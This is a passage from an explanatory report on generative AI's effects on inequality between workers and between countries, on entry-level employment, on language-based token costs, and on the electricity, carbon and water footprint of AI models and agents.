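Roldán-Monés attributes the difference to whether a worker can copy the answer. Customers often have the same problems, so the support assistant could pass on what the best agents had written. Agents pasted its replies into the chat more than 80% of the time. A debater has to choose an argument, understand it and defend it against an unpredictable opponent, so people who already know more can get more out of the same text.

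Other studies partly support this explanation. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Such advice is hard to copy because owners have to decide which suggestions suit their business. Even in the Argentine experiment, where AI could write most of the reply, more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which helps to explain why a gap remained.

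But the type of task can't fully explain which workers gain most from AI, because studies of programmers have reached opposite results. According to Cruces and colleagues, three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers. A study of data from more than 160,000 developers instead found gains mainly among experienced ones.

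Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. In their model, workers either do a task themselves or delegate it to the technology. The effect on inequality depends on how good the technology is compared with each worker, and on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at others. In many cases they study, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves.

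Generative AI can close the gap between two workers and then, as it improves, put the weaker one ahead. Suppose Ana's written answers are worth 10 points and her phone calls 4, while Ben's answers are worth 4 and his calls 6. Ana leads by 14 points to 10. If an AI system can write answers worth 8 points, Ben delegates his and Ana doesn't, and they tie at 14. If a later version writes answers worth 12 points, both delegate, and Ben leads by 18 to 16 because they now differ only in their phone calls. If Ana had been better at both tasks, the gap would have shrunk but she would have stayed ahead. An experiment with one version of an AI system can therefore give a correct result that doesn't hold for the next.

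Together, the experiments suggest that gaps shrink when beginners can use AI output mostly unchanged and the AI system is better than the beginners but not much better than the experts. Gaps are more likely to grow when people have to judge the output, adapt it or respond to others in real time. This is a reasonable working rule, but the results for programmers show that it won't predict every case.

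### Ten workers and a fixed amount of work

These experiments measure output, not who keeps a job or what it pays. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions whether smaller performance gaps mean less inequality, and a hypothetical firm illustrates why they might not.

Suppose a firm employs five juniors who each produce 60 units a day and five seniors who each produce 100, 800 in total. AI raises a junior's output to 90 and a senior's to 110. The ten could now produce 1,000 units, but customers still want only 800. If the firm keeps all its seniors, they produce 550 units, and it needs three juniors to make the rest. The output gap between employed juniors and seniors has halved, from 40 units to 20, but two juniors have lost their income.

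Suppose the firm originally paid a dollar per unit. The table shows what happens if daily pay stays the same after AI arrives, and what happens if it rises in line with output.

| | Before AI | After AI, pay unchanged | After AI, pay rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pay of an employed junior | $60 | $60 | $90 |
| Daily pay of a senior | $100 | $100 | $110 |
| Gap among people with jobs | $40 | $40 | $20 |
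| Average for all five original juniors | $60 | $36 | $54 |
| Gap between the two original groups | $40 | $64 | $56 |
| Total daily wages | $800 | $680 | $820 |

A survey of the firm's current staff would show that the gap had stayed the same or shrunk, but including the two former employees would show that it had widened in both cases. The situation in the last column is unlikely to continue, because the firm would be paying more in wages than before, plus the cost of the AI, to make the same 800 units.

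The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the firm keeps all five seniors. Four seniors and four juniors would also make 800 units, and at the old rates of pay they would cost $640 a day instead of $680. AI has made juniors cheaper per unit of output, so a firm that cared only about this week's output would let a senior go. It might still keep all five because seniors also do work that isn't counted in the output figure, such as training others and handling unusual cases. Leaving a junior post empty is also easier than dismissing someone with ten years' service.

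The other assumption is that demand stays at 800. If the firm cut its prices and sales rose by a quarter, it would need all ten workers, and the gap would narrow without anyone losing a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose payroll study appears in the first section, likewise note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment depending on how strongly demand responds. A call centre is less able than many businesses to increase demand this way, because customers are unlikely to have many more problems just because answering them costs less.

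### Young workers in the United States

US payroll records fit the ten-worker example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but not among experienced workers. The shortfall grew from 15% in the data up to July 2025 to 19% by June 2026. Firms have adjusted the number of people they employ more than base pay, as in the example's column where pay stays the same.

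The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group. In the second, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously explain this difference.

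Education is the biggest complication. In firms with data going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to about 9 points. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, in which case the 18-point figure exaggerates AI's effect. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

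Remote work is another possible cause, because managers may find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home. Leigh cites research suggesting that remote work explains most of the slowdown in hiring young Americans. The payroll data provide only limited support for this, since accounting for remote work reduces the 18-point difference to about 15.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations concerned with work and skills, covers the whole US white-collar workforce. It puts the number of white-collar jobs at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring rather than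 to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it barely changed.

The figure of 1.5 million is weaker evidence about AI than the payroll comparison, because it measures the distance from an old trend and anything that has changed since 2019 could contribute to it. The report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The figures on job advertisements are more informative because they compare industries. The report also has a more hopeful side. The Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page describes AI as making office careers harder to enter, but also as opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them.

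Studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates of the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Yet *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but are not counted in the official rate did not change the result.

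Part of the conflict may come from what each measure counts. A graduate who hoped to become a junior analyst and now works in a shop is employed, so the loss appears in the earnings figures but not in the unemployment rate. In the payroll data, too, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the fall in exposed ones, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. For many young people, the harm from AI so far may be a worse first job rather than unemployment. A 5-point fall in employment is harder to reconcile with steady unemployment, although it applies only to the most exposed majors.

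### Why Denmark and Australia look different

Humlum and Vestergaard used a survey to find out which employers and workers had adopted chatbots, which the US payroll data don't record. They linked the survey to official records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024. When they compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and said they were much more productive.

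They also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline. If firms hire fewer beginners because AI does their work, the firms that use AI should cut back first.

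AI could reduce hiring without producing that pattern. A bank that expects to buy an AI system next year may stop recruiting trainees now, and an accountancy firm without AI may lose clients to one that has it. In both cases, firms that haven't adopted AI would hire fewer people, and the comparison would miss the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these problems with such comparisons and note that adoption is hard to measure. In Denmark, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer neither encouraged them nor provided tools or training, so many workers in the comparison group had used AI. The records also stop at the end of 2024, and the American gap has continued to widen since.

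The Danish data contain one sign that AI could help people move up. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, most noticeably into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Users who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. However, too few users switched to raise average earnings, and ambitious people may simply be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

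Leigh cites a report by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which found that entry-level employment outcomes there have mostly held up. This makes it less likely that AI reduces junior hiring everywhere, but it doesn't rule out an effect in the United States, where firms may have used AI differently or faced other pressures.

### Wages and the owners of capital

Even if pay became more equal, total incomes could become less equal. Suppose the ten-worker firm sells its 800 units for $1,000, and wages were 80% of sales before AI. If pay stays the same and two juniors leave, wages fall to 68% of sales. The $120 saved goes to the firm's owners and the company that supplies the AI, unless the firm passes some of it on to customers through lower prices.

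Leigh argues that this shift could outweigh any narrowing of wage gaps. He draws on a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so households with more capital gain more and the gains compound. According to a central banker's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, the poorer half of US households held less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth held 59%. Leigh adds that firms used to buy their own machines and computers, whereas many now get AI as a service from a few suppliers, who could collect income from every industry that depends on them. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, make a similar case with a model in which AI evens out skill differences within a task but moves economic value towards concentrated assets.

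Other economists are more optimistic about wages. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a study by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, who found that initially poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average than richer ones, unlike in earlier episodes of technical change. Their result concerns the labour market, so it and Leigh's argument about wealth could both be right. Leigh's argument is still a prediction, because the models show how income could move from workers to owners but don't measure how much has moved so far.

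### Data that would settle the dispute

The US payroll data are recent and detailed but don't show which firms use AI, while the Danish data show who uses it but end too early. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* says that standard labour statistics poorly capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, so they may also miss some of the work that AI creates.

The most useful dataset would link monthly payroll records to the date when each workplace began using AI, the tasks it used AI for and how heavily staff relied on it. It would also cover vacancies that managers cancelled or never advertised, and sales and prices, to show whether demand grew enough to keep everyone employed. Extending the Danish records to 2026 would be a good start. If firms that adopted AI still hired as many beginners as other firms after two more years of better models, it would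 be much harder to attribute the American gap to AI.

A large employer could provide stronger evidence by introducing an AI system in randomly selected offices and tracking hiring across all its offices for two years. If AI reduces junior hiring, the offices with the system should recruit fewer beginners, especially where the system does whole tasks. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should fall in offices where people work from home, with or without AI. The experiment wouldn't measure jobs lost at competitors. Researchers would need to compare whole industries or regions to find those losses.

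To measure inequality, researchers would also have to follow people who applied for junior posts and didn't get them, since payroll records cover only those who were hired. Tax records could show what these applicants earned over the next five or ten years, and whether they reached the senior jobs that a junior post would have trained them for. Company accounts could show how much of the savings on wages went to customers, shareholders and AI suppliers.

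## Does generative AI widen the gap between countries?

Suppose the retailer runs its call centre in Manila instead of at home. When the assistant takes over the simple questions, the Philippines loses the trainee posts, while the savings go to the retailer and its AI supplier, both of which may be American. But a nurse in a Philippine village without a doctor might use a similar assistant to decide which patients to send to hospital. AI could make the Philippines better off overall and still widen its gap with the United States, if Americans gain more.

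In the most optimistic growth scenario in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI raises the growth that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and that of developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9%. Developing economies gain too, but their lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted, a developing economy would take about 56 years to double in size relative to an advanced one, instead of about 25. The World Bank thinks developing countries could grow faster than this if they adopted AI more widely.

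### Expertise where it is scarce

Many developing countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and training more can take generations. The World Bank makes the hopeful case that AI could fill some of these gaps within a decade by helping less experienced people do more advanced work. AI's value depends on what people would otherwise have. An assistant that is right 85% of the time is a poor substitute for a specialist who is right 95% of the time, but it would clearly help a patient whose only alternative is a guess that is right 60% of the time.

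Some AI tools have achieved impressive results at low cost. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 per student. In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes.

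But much of the World Bank's evidence concerns predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, rather than generative AI. Its examples include weather forecasts for Indian farmers and a system that assigns Kenyan court cases to mediators. The AI that governments in poorer countries buy for internal work is also overwhelmingly predictive. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank says that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

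The benefits also depend on things AI can't supply, such as electricity, internet access and medical care. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet access, so at most about a third could rely on an online tutor in class. A text-message assistant would avoid part of this problem, but 89% of the region's 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so they would need one that works by voice. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it.

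AI tools can also be poorly suited to local conditions, even where everyone has access to them. In Nigeria, a clinical assistant trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. The World Bank therefore expects the largest benefits when local businesses adapt existing AI to local conditions, which costs far less than building an advanced model. Adaptation still requires data, computing power and skilled staff, and the poorest countries have the least of all three.

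### How far adoption differs

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) describes the method, which adjusts anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own products for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The table combines figures from that publication, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and, for the latest period, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

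| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. If the South is following the North's path a few years behind, the gap in points will widen for a while and then close. If the South instead levels off at, say, 25% because the remaining people lack devices or electricity, the gap will last. Four figures are too few to tell which is happening, especially since the periods changed from half-years to quarters.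 At its recent pace, the South would need more than two years to reach the North's level of early 2025.

Adoption in the poorest countries is far below these averages. According to the World Bank, by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Adoption was about 35 times as high in the richest group as in the poorest, and counting people without internet access would widen the gap. The figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they exclude other chatbots, such as China's DeepSeek.

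The gap between countries looks smaller among businesses. In a World Bank survey of formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 employees used AI chatbots, compared with about a quarter of firms in the United States. But the survey excluded firms with fewer than five workers, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. The gap was wider for more complex uses of AI than for chatbots.

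Speed is the best reason for optimism about adoption. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, electricity about 40, and computers and the internet about 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This is strong evidence that people in those countries can get access quickly, but traffic shows little about whether ChatGPT helps them earn or learn more.

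### What a sentence costs in another language

A farmer in Nigeria may pay more than a farmer in Iowa to ask the same model the same question, because vendors charge by the token and some languages need more tokens than others. Developers build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from a large collection of text, and strings of letters that are common in the collection get their own tokens. English is common in such collections, so many English words take one token, while a word in a rarer language may break into several. The extra tokens also use up more of the model's *context*, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once.

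Suppose a sentence takes 15 tokens in English and 45 in another language. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, reading a million of these sentences costs $30 in English and $90 in the other language. A model with a context of 128,000 tokens can hold about 8,500 of the English sentences but only about 2,800 of the others, so a helpline in the second language would have to drop the early parts of a long conversation sooner. If its customers also earn a tenth as much as English-speaking ones, the same service would cost them 30 times as large a share of their income.

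Ahia and colleagues documented this penalty in 2023. In the 2026 measurements by Roy and colleagues, described in the first section, GPT-4o's tokenizer used less than three times as many tokens for Bengali and Yoruba as for English. Falling prices help speakers of every language but don't change this ratio. If the price per token fell by 90%, the 45-token sentence would cost less than a third of what the 15-token sentence costs now, but still three times as much as its English equivalent. Only a tokenizer that suits the language better would reduce the ratio. Users of free chatbots don't pay per token, so the penalty falls first on businesses and public services that build products in these languages.

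Accuracy is harder to compare than price. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that tests of AI cover only a small fraction of them. For most languages, nobody knows how large the accuracy gap is. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Local adaptation may improve accuracy. In one comparison, an assistant built into a national health app was 93% accurate in initial patient triage, while a comparable foreign system was 85% accurate. The foreign system therefore made about twice as many errors, but the figures don't separate the effect of language from that of local medical practice.

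Language also seems to affect adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found lower adoption in countries where people mainly speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes some of Asia's faster adoption in early 2026, particularly in Japan, to models that handle Asian languages better. This suggests the language gap can shrink, but Japanese has a lot of digital text and its speakers have money to spend, so developers have more commercial reason to improve a model's Japanese than its Yoruba. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have enough data and digital use to be included in AI systems, so for many of them the main obstacle is a lack of investment.

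### Why lower exposure doesn't protect poor countries

Generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). It could make people more productive in a further 18.7% of jobs in the first group and 16.2% in the second. A larger share of workers in high-income countries write, analyse and process information for a living. Generative AI is good at those tasks, but it can't do manual work such as harvesting crops or repairing motorcycles.

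Lower exposure means fewer jobs at immediate risk, but it also limits the gains. On current trends, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that difference to wider adoption in advanced economies, which developing countries can try to match. The part that comes from the kinds of work people do will be harder to change, because a farming country can't quickly shift to office work.

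The exposed jobs are also disproportionately important in developing countries, where office and professional services provide a growing share of middle-class jobs. In Latin America, the workers most exposed to generative AI are mainly urban, educated and formally employed. They are often the easiest people for a government to tax, so if they lost their jobs, tax revenue could fall by a larger percentage than employment. Few workers in developing countries have social insurance. Evidence from China and India already links generative AI to fewer job advertisements, especially for entry-level white-collar posts, although ChatGPT's effect on jobs has been much smaller in poorer countries than in rich ones.

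A country can lose work because of decisions made abroad. If a foreign retailer stops paying a Manila firm $1 million a year for its call centre and pays an American AI vendor $300,000 instead, the Philippines loses $1 million a year in exports, even if no Philippine company has adopted AI. Call centres and back-office services have helped the economies of India and the Philippines grow. The World Bank cites a large online freelancing platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with losses concentrated in occupations that AI can easily replace.

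The 39% figure comes from a single platform, and freelance contracts are easier to end than call-centre contracts. Some other studies found that AI might increase outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others found no measurable effect. The World Bank also found that employment in developing countries had grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. Some countries are also gaining exports. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but a country that loses call-centre work won't necessarily be able to make electronics instead.

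### A few suppliers

Computing power is far more concentrated than the use of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. At some steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. Examples are NVIDIA in the design of AI chips, TSMC in the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print them. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the annual output of most developing countries.

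A country doesn't need to build AI to use it widely. IT之家 reported that 64.3% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice the 33.0% in the United States. The concentration of AI development in a few countries has an advantage for poorer countries, because they can adapt models that cost someone else billions of dollars to develop. But the suppliers can charge high prices, keep most of the profits and decide who gets access.

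Access could become a political tool. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", though it bases this warning on who controls the supply, not on past cases of suppliers cutting countries off. Developers have begun to hold back some models that exceed their own risk limits, and the panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful ones. These restrictions don't by themselves widen the gap between countries, since a clinic in Ghana and a clinic in Ohio might both be unable to use such a model. They would widen it if developers or governments gave domestic and allied customers access first. There are signs that alliances matter. The World Bank notes that the countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, have strong defence and trade ties with the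 United States.

### Can open-weight models close the gap?

Anyone can download the weights, or learned numerical values, of an *open-weight model*. A Nigerian company that runs a health helpline on such a model can keep patients' data in the country, adapt the model to Yoruba and go on using it if the developer raises its prices or leaves the market. The developer can't revoke access, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out. A company that rents a closed model has none of these protections.

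There is evidence that this lowers the barrier to building AI products. The World Bank found that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Groups in Southeast Asia have used open models to create SEA-LION, which sometimes outperforms the largest global models in local languages. The African company Lelapa AI trained a model, InkubaLM, from scratch in five African languages.

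Open weights remove the need for one supplier's permission, but not other kinds of dependence. To serve millions of people, the helpline would still need chips or rented cloud computing, which American and Chinese companies largely control. It would also have to use the model's tokenizer, so a sentence split into three times as many tokens would take more computing, even with no per-token fee. And it would depend on developers to keep publishing good open models, though the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

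If the helpline used an open-weight model, it would also be responsible for safety, because the model's producer can't monitor its use or stop misuse. Adapting the model can also weaken its safeguards. A ministry with few technical staff may find it easier to rent a closed model, even if that makes it more dependent on the provider. The World Bank recommends combining open models with computing centres that several countries share. That would spread the cost, but the chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

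Cheap open models can narrow the gap between rich and middle-income countries, where many programmers already have computers and a good connection. They help much less in low-income countries where the main obstacles are electricity, internet access and literacy, so the gap among developing countries could grow even while the average developing country catches up with rich ones.

### Trends that would decide the question

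Adoption figures would be more useful if Microsoft or other companies separated low-income from middle-income countries and reported how much people use AI as well as whether they use it. The gap would look temporary if the North's lead shrank in both percentage points and ratio over several years and daily use at work rose in the poorest countries, but lasting if adoption levelled off in the South while it kept rising in the North. The companies that run chatbots and cloud services could also publish how much computing each country uses, which would be a better measure of access than where the machines are.

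Evaluators could test each new model on the same tasks in a few hundred languages and record the tokens used and the errors made. If the token ratio between languages fell but errors stayed the same, the service would be cheaper without being better. Researchers could also compare what India and the Philippines earn from exporting call-centre and back-office work with what they earn from exporting services that AI can't easily provide. A lasting fall in only the first group would support the concern that AI widens the gap between countries, while growth in both would count against it.

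Growth in income per person is the most direct measure of the gap, but many other things affect it, including debt, wars and commodity prices. A better test would compare similar developing countries that got reliable internet access, or a good model in their main language, at different times. If the early ones pulled ahead in learning, health and income, optimists would be right about what AI can do, and the gap would depend on how soon the other countries got the same access or models. If the early ones pulled ahead only in chatbot use, wider access alone would probably not close the gap.

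## Effects on electricity, water, local communities and the open web

A data centre uses a fraction of a watt-hour of electricity to answer a question from one of the retailer's customers, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a few seconds. Across the mid-Atlantic United States, data centres have added billions of dollars to the cost of keeping enough power plants ready. People tend to conclude that AI's effects on power and water are trivial if they start from the first figure, and substantial if they start from the second. The two kinds of figure are compatible, but comparing them requires knowing what each one includes.

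### From one answer to its carbon and water

*Life-cycle assessment* adds up a product's environmental effects, from the mining of raw materials through manufacture, transport and use to disposal. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) distinguishes two versions. An attributional assessment gives each product its share of the total effects, while a consequential one predicts what would change if the product came onto the market. An attributional study of the retailer's assistant would assign it part of the data centre's electricity. A consequential study would examine whether a gas plant runs for longer because of the assistant, and whether the call centre now uses less power. The figures below are attributional.

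In simplified form, the calculation has four steps:

- facility energy = computing energy × power usage effectiveness
- carbon from running = facility energy × carbon intensity of the electricity
- water = computing energy × water usage effectiveness + facility energy × water intensity of the electricity
- hardware share = footprint of making the hardware × hours used ÷ total working hours in its lifetime

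*Power usage effectiveness* is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.09, Google's average, means that cooling and other overheads add 9%. *Water usage effectiveness* is the litres of water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. The second half of the water formula covers the water that power plants consume.

Google researchers applied most of this chain to the company's Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips accounted for 0.14, other processors and memory for 0.06, machines kept idle in reserve for 0.02, and overheads for 0.02. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

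The carbon estimate of 0.03 grams per prompt uses a *market-based* intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives Google credit for the clean power it buys. The *location-based* intensity, which reflects the grids that supply its data centres, was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and would raise the estimate to about 0.09 grams per prompt, including the hardware share. The lower estimate is useful for judging Google's purchases of clean power, and the higher one for estimating what the local power plants emitted.

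The published water figure, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, covers only the water consumed at the data centres. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that generating electricity in the United States consumes an average of 2.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, power plants would add about 0.55 millilitres, roughly tripling the total. Saving water on site can also require more electricity. Google often uses water cooling because it needs less energy, but plans to cool new data centres in dry areas with air.

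### What it took to build one model

The prompt figures so far exclude the work of creating the model. López-Rauhut and colleagues studied that work for Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months. Kyutai gave them its logs, including records of 3,534 training runs. Developers who report a model's footprint usually count only the final training run, which for Moshi made up less than 4% of the computing. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to experiments that checked which design choices mattered.

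Kyutai's whole Moshi project used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 727 people in France use in a year, and caused 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Reporting only the final run would have given a figure below 13 tonnes. About a third of the total came from making the hardware, including the graphics processors (GPUs, the main AI chips). Making one GPU causes about 270 kilograms of emissions, and a GPU that lasts four years and is busy 60% of the time works for about 21,000 hours. The project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, equal to the working lives of about 155 GPUs, so its share of the emissions from making GPUs was about 42 tonnes.

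The project also consumed about 19 million litres of water, of which the data centre used about 1 million. Power plants accounted for the rest, because France relies heavily on nuclear power, which needs a lot of cooling. (One table in the paper swaps these two figures.) In Poland, where coal and gas supply much of the electricity, running the same computers would have consumed about 7 million litres but caused 15 times the emissions. A developer who chose a location by carbon emissions alone could therefore make a water shortage worse.

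Moshi is an unusual case because Kyutai was a new laboratory attempting a new kind of model. The final run took about 15% of the computing for the more conventional language model inside Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite shares of 31% for an earlier language model, BLOOM, and from 18% to two-thirds for versions of another, OLMo. The electricity figure is also an estimate, because Kyutai hadn't metered its use. The researchers assumed that the GPUs were working at 95% of capacity. At 50%, the estimates for energy and water would both be 27% lower. The results still give good reason to distrust any footprint that covers only the final run.

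### A billion prompts and 55 gigawatts

At 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion prompts a day use 240 megawatt-hours, an average of 10 megawatts. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or 5,500 times as much.

An error in Google's figure can't explain the difference. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat answers from a major assistant fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, found a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a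 message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Even that figure would raise the 10 megawatts only to 25.

This is partly because data centres do much else, such as storing files and running websites. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that servers designed for AI will use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026. That would be about 20 gigawatts, still 2,000 times the load from a billion prompts.

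A median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest uses take. If 99 people each send a prompt that takes 0.24 watt-hours and one person gives a coding agent a task that takes 150 watt-hours, the median is still 0.24 but the average is 1.74, about seven times as high. Total demand depends on the average. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical prompt, and acknowledge that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy.

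The table uses Bahi's central estimates to repeat the billion-a-day calculation for other tasks.

| Task | Energy per task (watt-hours) | Range of estimates | Average power for a billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 14 megawatts |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 50 megawatts |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 200 megawatts |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 5.2 gigawatts |
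| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 6.3 gigawatts |

If a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and gave agents ten tasks every day, they would use about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this to illustrate scale, not as a forecast.

The figures for agents matter most and are the least reliable. An agent calls a model many times for a single request and rereads a growing record of its work each time. Bahi's figure of 150 watt-hours is based on one analyst's records of their own use, and no provider has published how much energy the rereading takes. Couch (2026), another of Bahi's sources, describes the estimate in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* as "napkin math". *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the electricity directly and found that a coding task used about 830 watt-hours, compared with 15 for a mathematics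 problem. But it ran one agent at a time. Commercial services save energy by processing many requests together, so 830 is probably too high for ordinary use.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, suggests measuring energy per successful task. An agent that uses 100 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 200 watt-hours per success on average. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time uses only about 167 per success, even though each attempt takes more energy.

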